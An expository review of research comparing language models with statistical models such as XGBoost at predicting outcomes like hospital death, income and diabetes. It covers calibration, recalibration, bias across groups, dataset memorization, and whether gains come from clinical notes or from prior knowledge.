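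The risk implied by a patient's findings depends on the hospital's death rate, which is not in the patient's record. Suppose a set of findings is four times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. In a hospital where 5% of patients die, the odds of death before the findings are 1 to 19. The findings multiply the odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or a risk of 17%. In a hospital where 20% die, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same findings raise them to 4 to 4, or a risk of 50%. A language model that gives this patient the same risk in both hospitals must be wrong in at least one.

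The prompt can name the population, as Cruz and colleagues' prompt did, or state the local death rate. Finding that rate takes little work, because a hospital can count its deaths without matching each one to a record. But somebody still has to check that the model adjusts its predictions by the right amount.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* that language models often identify the features that matter but misjudge how common the outcome is. They tested models on 31 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same year, had medians of 0.71 and 0.17. On many datasets, a model's probabilities were either too high or too low across the whole range.

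The probabilities still helped to show which predictions to trust. Predictions with probabilities close to 0 or 1 were more often correct, especially on tasks where the model ranked people well. The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled data also helped to show whether it would rank people well, and was a better guide than the model's own estimate of its performance. But unlabelled data cannot show how often the outcome occurs, however much of it there is.

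A tabular baseline learns how common the outcome was among the people it was trained on, and that rate may also be wrong for the people it is used on. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used other questionnaires to predict which students at a Chinese university would score above a cut-off for depression symptoms. They trained XGBoost on first-year students, 16% of whom were above the cut-off, and tested it on second-year students (24%) and third-year students (28%). XGBoost still had a lower Brier score than the GPT and Gemini models they tested.

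### Multiple-choice answers and stated numbers

The most detailed test of calibration is the 2024 census study by Cruz and colleagues, who had 17 models predict a person's income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and change of address. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the study shows how much calibration depends on the way a researcher gets the probability.

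Sixteen of the 17 were pairs of a base model and an instruction-tuned version. A base model has only learned to continue text, while developers have trained an instruction-tuned model further to answer questions and follow requests. Here are some of the results for income, from 160,000 test cases:

| Model | Multiple choice, AUROC | Multiple choice, ECE | Stated number, AUROC | Stated number, ECE |
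|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.03, and XGBoost had 0.90 and 0.00.

When the risk came from the token probabilities of two multiple-choice answers, the base models were underconfident and gave nearly everybody a risk close to 0.5. The instruction-tuned models were overconfident and often gave risks close to 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUROC, but on average the base version's confidence in the answer it gave the higher probability was 7 percentage points below its accuracy, and the instruction-tuned version's was 22 points above.

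Instruction tuning spread out Mixtral 8x7B's scores even when the model was given only a person's place of birth and race. Cruz and colleagues started with those two facts and added more two at a time, and the instruction-tuned version's scores were always much more spread out than the base version's. One possible reason is that instruction tuning uses many questions with a single right answer, and a confident model does well on those.

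Asking for the risk as a number in the model's written answer improved the calibration of most instruction-tuned models, but slightly lowered AUROC on four of the five tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this is because the models use only a few different numbers. If a model gives a thousand people the same risk of 0.7, it can't rank them against each other.

Good calibration on one task did not carry over to the others. GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.05 for income but 0.23 for employment and 0.22 for change of address. On the address task, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B had the best-calibrated stated probabilities, with an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.50 and its Brier score was 0.20, about the same as a constant forecast would get. No language model had a Brier score below 0.20 on that task, while XGBoost scored 0.16.

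### Four prompts for the same patients

Kuo's study of bleeding in the brain, published in July 2026, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on the same 18 fields as XGBoost. Of the 435 test patients, 86 (19.7%) died. Kuo tried four prompts, with and without example patients and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The shares of patients in the table are calculated from the published error rates. The best cut-off balances the two kinds of error.

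| Model and prompt | AUROC | Patients with a risk above 0.5 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, zero-shot | 0.874 | 54% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, reasoning | 0.868 | 46% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 44% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, examples | 0.861 | 69% | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 15% | 0.16 |

Kuo did no formal calibration analysis and warns against treating the cut-offs as direct evidence of poor calibration. But the published error rates allow a rough check. At its best cut-off, the zero-shot prompt flagged about 149 patients, each with a stated risk of roughly 86% or more. Only 65 of them (44%) died, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

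The cut-offs also suggest that GPT-5.3 Instant's probabilities are not calibrated. Kuo chose the cut-offs to maximize the Youden index, which is the share of deaths caught minus the share of survivors wrongly flagged. Suppose a model is calibrated, the death rate is $p$, and we flag one more patient with risk $r$ in a group of $N$. On average, this adds $r/(Np)$ to the first share and $(1-r)/(N(1-p))$ to the second. The first increase is larger whenever $r>p$, so the best cut-off for a calibrated model is the death rate. XGBoost's cut-off of 0.16 is close to the death rate of 0.197, while GPT-5.3 Instant's cut-offs are about four times as high.

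The wording of the prompt hardly changed how the model ranked patients, but it changed the probabilities a lot. AUROC stayed between 0.861 and 0.874, while the share of patients given a risk above 0.5 ranged from 44% to 69%. The highest share came from the prompt whose example patients had all died. A hospital that treated everyone above 0.5 would treat very different numbers of patients depending on the prompt.

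The exact model is also uncertain, because the ChatGPT web interface did not show which version of GPT-5.3 Instant was running. If the provider updates the model, the same prompt may give different risks, and a hospital would have no obvious way to tell.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Yang and colleagues repeated their prompts for 2,258 students, the GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 23.6% of them and the Gemini model for 1.5%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not clearly solve the problem for GPT in a smaller test.

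Their results also show how a cut-off of 0.5 can favour a language model. At that cut-off, GPT's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes) on the second-year students was 0.732, and XGBoost's was 0.674. XGBoost reached 0.738 with a cut-off chosen on first-year students to limit false alarms. As in the births competition, 0.5 was too high a cut-off for a model trained on people who mostly did not have the outcome.

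### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's ranking is good but its probabilities are wrong, an analyst can recalibrate it using people with known outcomes. The usual method is Platt scaling, also known as logistic recalibration. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), a study of statistical models, writes it as

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}}),$$

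where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln(p/(1-p))$ is the logarithm of the odds. A negative $a$ lowers every risk. A value of $b$ below 1 makes the risks less extreme. Perfectly calibrated predictions would give $a=0$ and $b=1$. As long as $b$ is positive, everybody stays in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model they had fine-tuned on hospital records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Before the correction, the model's average predicted risk was 21%, but only 6% of patients developed diabetes. The fitted values were $a=-1.57$ and $b=1.005$, which divide everyone's odds by about 4.8. A risk of 50% becomes 17%, and the average risk becomes 6%. Since $b$ is almost exactly 1, the spread of the risks was about right and nearly all of the error was in their overall level.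 Fine-tuning on local patients had evidently not made the model's average risk match the local rate of diabetes.

The corrected probabilities were well calibrated but not very informative. The language model's Brier score was 0.054, while giving everyone a 6% risk would score about 0.056. After the same correction, XGBoost scored 0.053 and logistic regression 0.057. The language model and XGBoost had similar AUROCs (0.737 and 0.731), but XGBoost had the higher AUPRC (0.211 against 0.146).

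Occasionally a language model's probabilities need little correction. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict, at three points after a brain aneurysm burst, whether part of the brain would later lose its blood supply. Fitting the formula gave values of $a$ between −0.35 and −0.04 and of $b$ between 0.81 and 0.97. The best cut-offs were 32% to 35%, close to the outcome rate of about 30% that the published error rates imply. However, the study was small enough that the 95% interval for one value of $b$ ran from 0.44 to 1.18.

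Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but can do worse. Instead of a fixed formula, it uses a step function that never decreases, and the data determine the height of each step. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of cancer survival models, Platt scaling largely corrected the probabilities but isotonic regression did not help, probably because it fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Isotonic regression also gives everyone on the same step the same risk, so it can no longer rank them against each other.

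### How many labelled cases does this take?

A few hundred cases are enough for a rough correction if the outcome is fairly common. With 300 patients and 60 deaths, the 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 16% to 25%. If only 18 of the 300 die, the interval runs from about 4% to 9%, so the corrected risks could easily be too high or too low by half. Estimating $b$ as well adds uncertainty.

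A hospital with 300 labelled patients no longer needs a model that works without labels. As earlier sections showed, statistical models often predict better than language models once they have between a few dozen and a few hundred cases to learn from. Recalibration requires estimating only two numbers, far fewer than a new statistical model usually does, so a recalibrated language model may be the better choice for some range of sample sizes. The hospital would have to compare the two on patients it had not used to fit either.

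A hospital that knows only its overall outcome rate could keep $b$ at 1 and choose $a$ so that the average prediction matches that rate. This needs no individual labels, and it would have fixed most of the error in the diabetes model. It would not have fixed the overconfident multiple-choice answers in the census study, because their spread was wrong as well. Whichever method the hospital uses, it should recheck the correction after any change to the prompt or the model.

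### Calibration for different groups

A model can be calibrated for a whole population but not for groups within it. On the census income task, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, and the instruction-tuned Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. These were the two worst of the 17 models, and some base models were biased in the opposite direction. Asking GPT-4o mini to state a number reduced the differences between groups.

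Applying one correction to everybody can't remove such a gap, because two people with the same raw score get the same corrected score even if one belongs to a group whose scores are consistently too low. The intensive care study on transfer learning fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each diagnosis group. This can correct each group's probabilities and also change the overall ranking by moving one group up or down relative to another. But every group needs enough outcomes. If 18 of a hospital's 300 labelled patients had the outcome, a group that made up a tenth of the patients would have about two patients with the outcome.

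## Do the gains come from the text or from prior knowledge?

When language models predict from coded fields, any advantage they have comes mostly from prior knowledge and shrinks as a statistical model gets more labelled cases. When they also read notes, most of the advantage seems to come from facts in the notes, many of which a statistical model could use too. Memorization of public datasets is a real problem, but it can't explain many of their wins on records about people, because the language models that might have memorized those records usually lost.

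### Five possible sources

Suppose a language model reads patients' records and notes and predicts death better than XGBoost does. There are at least five possible reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Possible source of the gain | Test |
|---|---|
| Facts that are only in the text | Give the statistical model the text too, as word counts or embeddings |
| Prior knowledge of what the fields mean | Hide or shuffle the field names and values |
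| Better use of the same information | Give both models the same fields and the same training cases |
| Leakage | Cut the notes off before the outcome |
| Memorization | Use private data, or data newer than the language model |

A test of prior knowledge can also be affected by memorization. Shuffling the field names, for example, makes it harder for a language model to recognize a dataset it has memorized, so a worse score afterwards could mean that the model had relied on either prior knowledge or memory. Bigan and Dufour avoided this problem by hiding the field names in datasets newer than their language models.

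### Hiding and shuffling the names

Hegselmann and colleagues tested how much names matter to T0, the 2021 model they used, in three ways. They removed the column names, leaving only a list of values. They gave each value the name of a different column. They also swapped the values within each column, so that "married" might become "divorced". Each swap was the same in every row, so a model could learn the new meanings from enough labelled rows.

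Averaged over nine public datasets, all three changes made T0's predictions worse when it had few or no labelled rows, and swapping the values did the most damage. By 256 labelled rows, the differences had nearly disappeared. These are the AUROCs for the bank deposit dataset:

| Labelled rows | Intact | No names | Wrong names | Swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
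| 16 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

T0's score of 0.38 is the most informative result here, because a model with no prior knowledge would score about 0.5 however the values were swapped. T0 did worse than guessing because it applied what it knew to values that now meant something else. The exact score depends on which values were swapped. Without labelled rows, wrong column names did not lower performance on this dataset, probably because a job or a marital status is recognizable whatever name is in front of it.

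Hegselmann and colleagues analysed T0's zero-shot predictions of income in the same way as its predictions of death, and compared the weights with those of a logistic regression trained on the real outcomes. The five features that raised T0's predictions most were capital gains and four kinds of degree, and all five were in the trained model's top seven. But T0 gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate, while the trained model did the reverse. The feature that lowered T0's predictions most was working "without pay", which had only a small weight in the trained model. T0's predictions reflected roughly which facts go with a high income, but were less accurate about how much each one matters.

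The amount of money in the question also seems to have had little effect on T0's answers. The income data come from 1994, and US prices had risen by 79% by 2021. Hegselmann and colleagues adjusted the $50,000 in the question for inflation, then the dollar amounts in the records, then both. Neither AUROC nor accuracy changed, so T0's answers probably depended on whether a person sounded well paid.

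Those datasets are public, so they could have been in T0's training data. The insurance records in the same paper are private, and T0 still predicted death with an AUROC of 0.70 without any labelled patients. In a test of different inputs, T0 scored 0.59 with age, sex and race alone, and 0.67 when each patient's most frequent conditions were added. Rewriting the names of the conditions in lay language or medical jargon changed the score by no more than 0.01. This is good evidence of prior knowledge, since T0 can't have memorized the records and didn't depend on one particular wording.

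Newer models have shown the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B lost their advantage on small samples when Bigan and Dufour hid what the numbers meant, and Llama 2 was much worse at predicting jobs when Athey and colleagues replaced the job titles with codes.

### Has the model seen the data before?

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the value of the NASDAQ index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. For 2020, which its training data covered, its average error was 0.07%. For 2022, after the training data ended, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value. GPT-4 had memorized the 2020 values, so a test on that year alone would have wrongly suggested that it could predict the stock market.

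They then tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized 11 tabular datasets. Most such datasets exist as plain text files, which can end up in a language model's training data like any other text. There were four tests:

- The header test shows the model the first rows of the file and asks it to continue word for word.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one highly unusual value in a row, such as a name or a long decimal, and asks for it.
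- The first token test asks only for the start of the next row.

Both models could continue the opening rows of all six datasets that had been freely available before 2021. There was also evidence that the models had memorized later rows of four of the six, including the diabetes dataset of 768 women that Hegselmann and colleagues used. Both models had memorized only the opening rows of the census income dataset, known as Adult. Neither had memorized any rows of the five newer or restricted datasets.

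To measure how much memorization helped, Bordt and colleagues changed the data in ways that should not affect a prediction. They altered digits that didn't matter, rounded numbers and replaced names such as "BMI" with "Body mass index". With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorized datasets and did not fall on the new ones. That drop is twice the largest gap between COMPAS and any of the four language models in the Broward County study, so memorization on that scale could easily put a language model ahead of a statistical model that would otherwise beat it.

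These tests can prove that a model has memorized some of a dataset, but failing them is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied the same tests to newer models and recovered almost nothing from Adult, one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning. On the famous iris flower dataset, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows correctly, while a Llama model with 8 billion completed five. The paper concludes that a model's ability to recite a dataset is an unreliable guide to whether it has seen it.

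A model can also have learned a lot about a dataset without being able to recite it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-32B the first few column names of the Adult dataset. The model didn't reproduce the remaining names exactly, but it named the dataset and described its use in predicting income. A model trained on many tutorials about Adult may have learned which columns matter most in that dataset. Such learning is partly prior knowledge and partly contamination, and no recitation test can separate the two.

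*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) rates nearly all the public datasets in Hegselmann and colleagues' study, including Adult and the German credit data, as at high risk of contamination. But exposure to a dataset doesn't necessarily help. With no labelled rows, T0 scored only 0.53 on the German credit data, so it can't have recalled many of the answers.

### COMPAS, loans and hospital records

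Bordt and colleagues tested 11 datasets, but not COMPAS or MIMIC. They have released their tests as a software package, so it would be easy to run them on the public COMPAS records.

The published accuracies already limit how much memorization could have helped. Suppose a language model recalled the true outcome for a fifth of the defendants and was right about 63% of the rest. Its accuracy would be

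$$0.2\times1+0.8\times0.63\approx70\%.$$

When Tan and colleagues gave four language models only a short description of each defendant, none did better than about 65%. The models may have recalled a few outcomes, but not enough to beat COMPAS. The descriptions were also written in sentences, which would make them harder for a model to match to rows in a file.

Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a dataset from the credit scoring company FICO, which people must register to download. The models could give its column names and typical values but showed no sign of having memorized its rows. The LendingClub and credit card datasets from the earlier section on loans are easier to obtain. The language models did worse on those than the best statistical models, so memorization can't have given them a false advantage. If it helped them at all, their true disadvantage is larger than the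 results show.

MIMIC is more like the FICO data, because researchers have to request access and accept a data use agreement. Its records are therefore less likely to be in a general language model's training data. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on discharge summaries, the baselines were more likely to have had the advantage of prior exposure. Developers had trained three of the five BERT models, including GatorTron, on notes from MIMIC-III, which come from the same hospital as the test patients' notes.

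### Do language models make better use of the same facts?

There is little evidence that a language model can find patterns a statistical model misses in ordinary rows of data when it isn't told what the fields mean. When Bordt and colleagues removed the field names and standardized the numbers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still predicted better than chance, but they learned less from each example than traditional methods did, and they did worse as the number of fields increased. GPT-4 improved with more examples, while GPT-3.5 hardly did.

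The strongest case that a language model can improve predictions without new facts comes from combining it with a statistical model. In *Reciprocal Co-Training*, Tian, Kitessa and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 2,192 patients with multiple sclerosis would relapse within three years of their first visit. They wrote each patient's coded fields as a list of names and values and gave it to ClinicalBERT, an older text model trained on hospital notes. They compressed its embedding of each list into five numbers and added these to the input columns of a random forest. They then used the forest's predictions as part of the feedback for training ClinicalBERT further, and repeated the cycle.

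The forest's AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.721 with ClinicalBERT and to 0.720 with Qwen2-7B, a much larger general model. All the information in the text was also in the table, so the gain can't have come from extra facts.

The gain may not have come from prior knowledge either. ClinicalBERT learned from the same labelled patients as the forest, so the forest was in effect receiving a second trained model's output. Combining two different models often helps even when neither contains any medical knowledge. Repeating the experiment with meaningless field names would show whether prior knowledge mattered. The gain could also be partly luck, since the result comes from one run and about 440 test patients. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.027.

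### The same patients with and without their notes

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll et al., 2025) tested how much notes add when they can't reveal the outcome. The researchers took the discharge summaries of 1,001 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV and deleted the account of the stay itself, leaving the reason for admission, medical history, medications, allergies, family and social history, and the first physical examination. They also made a short template for each patient with only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

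Eight language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, used each version to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, as about 7% of patients did. Logistic regression, XGBoost and a random forest were trained on templates of other patients.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the language models and the statistical models performed similarly on the templates, but the F1 scores behind this conclusion don't appear to measure the same thing. On the templates, GPT-OSS-120B and the random forest both predicted survival for practically everyone, yet GPT-OSS-120B got an F1 of 0.48 and the random forest got 0.00. These figures are consistent with averaging F1 over both outcomes for the language models but calculating it for deaths alone for the statistical models.

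A fairer measure is the average of the share of deaths that a model correctly predicted and the share of survivors that it correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5. The language models' scores come directly from the published results, and the statistical models' scores are calculated from their accuracy and recall and the 7% death rate.

| Model | Template | Admission note |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | – |
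| XGBoost | 0.64 | – |
| Random forest | 0.50 | – |
| Eight language models, average | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.57 | 0.74 |

On the templates, every language model did worse than logistic regression and XGBoost. With the notes, seven of the eight improved, and most of them passed the two statistical models. The average gain across all eight was 0.11. The exception was Phi-4, which predicted death for more than three quarters of the patients when given their notes. About 70 patients died, so small differences between individual models could be due to chance, but an improvement in seven of eight models is less likely to be.

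Accuracy gives the opposite impression, mostly because the models predicted fewer deaths from the templates than from the notes. It averaged 84% on the templates and 62% on the notes, and Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues write that templates improve it. But predicting survival for everyone would have been right 93% of the time.

The study therefore supports the idea that language models gain from facts in the text. It doesn't show that they use those facts better than a statistical model would, because it didn't test a statistical model that had the notes.

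### Changing a heart rate

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also changed one fact in a note at a time to see whether the predictions shifted. For example, they might change a heart rate from 94 to 120. They produced 166,731 altered versions.

The predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction 88% of the time on the templates but only 67% of the time on the full notes; chance would give about 50%. The change reversed the yes-or-no prediction in 22% of cases on the templates and 4% on the notes. The models relied much less on the vital signs when given the full notes, which suggests that their better predictions came from the rest of the text.

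A model may reasonably rely less on one heart rate if the note also mentions advanced cancer. The definition of the expected direction is also questionable. It treats a systolic blood pressure above 140 as just as severe as one of 70 or below, although very low blood pressure is usually the more urgent danger in intensive care. The patients' average was 129, which counts as "high" on this scale. A model with good medical knowledge would sometimes be marked wrong. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that treating high and low values alike is a limitation.

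Changing only a patient's ethnicity also changed the predictions. Where the effect was statistically significant, most models predicted longer intensive care stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White patients. Since nothing else in the record had changed, the difference must have come from what the models had learned in training, so their prior knowledge includes patterns like these as well as medical knowledge.

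### A partial breakdown of the hospital results

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough estimate of how much the text and the training each contributed. They tested daily measurements and discharge summaries separately, on what appear to be the same 200 patients. These are the AUROCs for death in hospital:

| Model | Measurements | Discharge summary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.860 | 0.940 | not tested |
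| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.840 | 0.976 | not tested |
| Best model trained on 8,750 patients | 0.943 (AdaCare) | 0.915 (GatorTron) | not tested |

DeepSeek-R1 with the summaries leads AdaCare with the measurements by 0.033. We can split this lead into what DeepSeek-R1 gained by switching to the summaries and what AdaCare gained over it on the measurements:

$$0.976-0.943=(0.976-0.840)-(0.943-0.840)=0.136-0.103.$$

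For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.080 − 0.083 = −0.003. So the summaries helped GPT-4o about as much as training on local patients helped AdaCare on the measurements, and they helped DeepSeek-R1 somewhat more than that. On the measurements alone, both language models did clearly worse than AdaCare. If this reasoning is right, DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from the summaries.

The scores of other language models support the same conclusion. The five that did best on the summaries had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98 on them, while each model's best score on the measurements was between 0.63 and 0.86. GPT-4o scored highest of the five on the measurements but lowest on the summaries. Skill at interpreting measurements evidently made little difference once a model could read the summary.

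The exact sizes of the gains are less reliable. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.737 on the measurements, which would make the gain from the summaries 0.239 instead of 0.136. Part of the gain also comes from leakage. The standard deviation of AdaCare's AUROC is 0.035, which is larger than DeepSeek-R1's lead.

The empty column is a bigger problem because the existing figures don't show how well a model trained on both the measurements and the summaries would do. If it reached 0.98, DeepSeek-R1's lead would come from the extra information, not from anything special about language models. If it reached only 0.95, DeepSeek-R1 would probably be better at reading.

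Two studies from the earlier section on clinical notes include a trained model that used both notes and measurements. In Ravichandran and colleagues' intensive care study, adding notes raised the language models' AUROC from about 0.88 to about 0.92, and the older baseline reached 0.90 with the same inputs. Most of the language models' advantage over a model with measurements alone therefore seems to come from the notes, and the remaining 0.01 to 0.03 from the choice of model. In the study of emergency admissions in New York, the trained combination of XGBoost and BERT clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

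GPT-5's result on parole hearings has the same limitation, because the statistical baseline didn't have the transcripts. Giving GPT-5 only the 91 administrative variables would show how much it gained from the transcripts.

### Broken legs or ordinary signs of severity?

A note can be useful because it mentions that a patient has advanced cancer or can't walk unaided. Unlike broken-leg facts, which are rare and nearly decisive, these facts are common among the very sick, and a hospital could add a column for each of them to its data.

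The size of a gain in AUROC gives a clue about which kind of fact produced it. For predictions of death, AUROC is the average share of survivors ranked below each patient who died. Suppose a formula has an AUROC of $A$, and a share $q$ of the people who died have a decisive fact in their notes. If the formula had ranked these people about as well as the others who died, and the note moves them to the top of the list, AUROC rises by

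$$q(1-A).$$

If the starting AUROC is 0.88 and there is a decisive fact for 2% of the deaths, the AUROC rises by 0.0024, which is far too small for most studies to detect. Ravichandran and colleagues found a gain of about 0.04, which would require a decisive fact for a third of the deaths.

Fewer broken-leg patients might be enough, because the formula had probably ranked them too low. If it had ranked them in the middle of the survivors, each would add 0.5 instead of 0.12, and decisive facts would have to be present in 8% of the deaths to produce the gain. Even 8% is too common to call rare. It seems more likely that most of the gain came from many ordinary facts that each changed a patient's risk by a small or moderate amount.

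In *DeVisE*, for example, the sample patient's template gives her age as 67 and lists mildly abnormal vital signs. Her note says she has stage IV lung cancer, has had a heart attack and a stroke, and needs oxygen through a face mask. A language model that reads the note should give her a much higher risk, but a statistical model could use this information too. Hospitals already record cancer, heart attacks and strokes as diagnosis codes, which the template left out. "Hospice", Yang's most useful word for predicting death after discharge, could also be a column in the statistical model's data.

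This also means a small average gain doesn't show that broken-leg facts are useless. If they affect one patient in a hundred, they could matter a lot for those patients and still barely change AUROC.

### A test for broken-leg cases

A direct test would compare a formula fitted to coded fields with a language model that reads the notes, using only the people for whom their predictions differ. Researchers would need to recalibrate both sets of probabilities first. Otherwise, a language model that overestimates everybody's risk would seem to disagree with the formula about nearly every patient. They should also decide what counts as a disagreement before they see any outcomes.

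Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, the language model gives 200 a much higher risk of death than the formula does. The formula gives these 200 an average risk of 5%, so it predicts 10 deaths. The language model gives them an average risk of 30%, so it predicts 60. If 40 die, the notes contained real information that the formula lacked, but the language model overestimated how much it raised their risk.

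The next step is to find out what the information was. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes reads the 200 notes and marks the fact that seems to explain each high predicted risk. To check the explanation, the researchers delete that fact and run the language model again, much as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed heart rates. This check matters because language models often explain their own predictions unreliably.

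| Fact in the note | Patients | Deaths the formula predicted | Actual deaths | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer or hospice care | 120 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Something rarer | 80 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The hospital can refit the formula with added columns for advanced cancer and hospice care. If the new formula predicts about 30 deaths in the first group, 24 of the 30 extra deaths came from ordinary facts that nobody had coded, and at most the other six came from broken-leg facts. The researchers would then do the same for patients whose risk was much lower according to the language model than according to the formula, since Meehl's broken leg made the event less likely.

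We can't answer this question from an average over all patients, such as the AUROCs that Zhu and colleagues report. Some studies in earlier sections come closer. When Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 each defendant's COMPAS score, slightly more than half of its changes to the COMPAS decisions were right. But the descriptions contained only a few standard facts about age and criminal record, so Llama had no unusual, decisive facts to find. In the New York study, GPT-4's changes to the trained model's probabilities did not improve the predictions overall, but the trained model had already used the text.

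The test needs many patients, because large disagreements are uncommon and only some of the patients they involve will die. Zhu and colleagues' test set would be far too small. MIMIC-IV has records of more than 65,000 intensive care patients, which should be enough if the researchers use only notes written before the prediction. Parole hearings are a more natural place to look for broken-leg facts, since the board asks people about their particular circumstances. But if GPT-5 strongly disagreed with the formula in a tenth of the 113 hearings, there would be only 11 cases to examine.
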